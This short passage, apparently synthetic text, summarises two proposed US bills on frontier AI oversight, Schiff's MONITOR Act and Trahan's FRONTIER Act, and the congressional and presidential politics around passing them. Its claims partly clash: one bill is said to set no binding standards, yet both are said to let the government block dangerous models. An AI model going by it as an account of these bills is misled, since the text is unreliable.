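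Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model, which would affect compute only indirectly. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but the president, who has rejected a slowdown, would still have to sign it.
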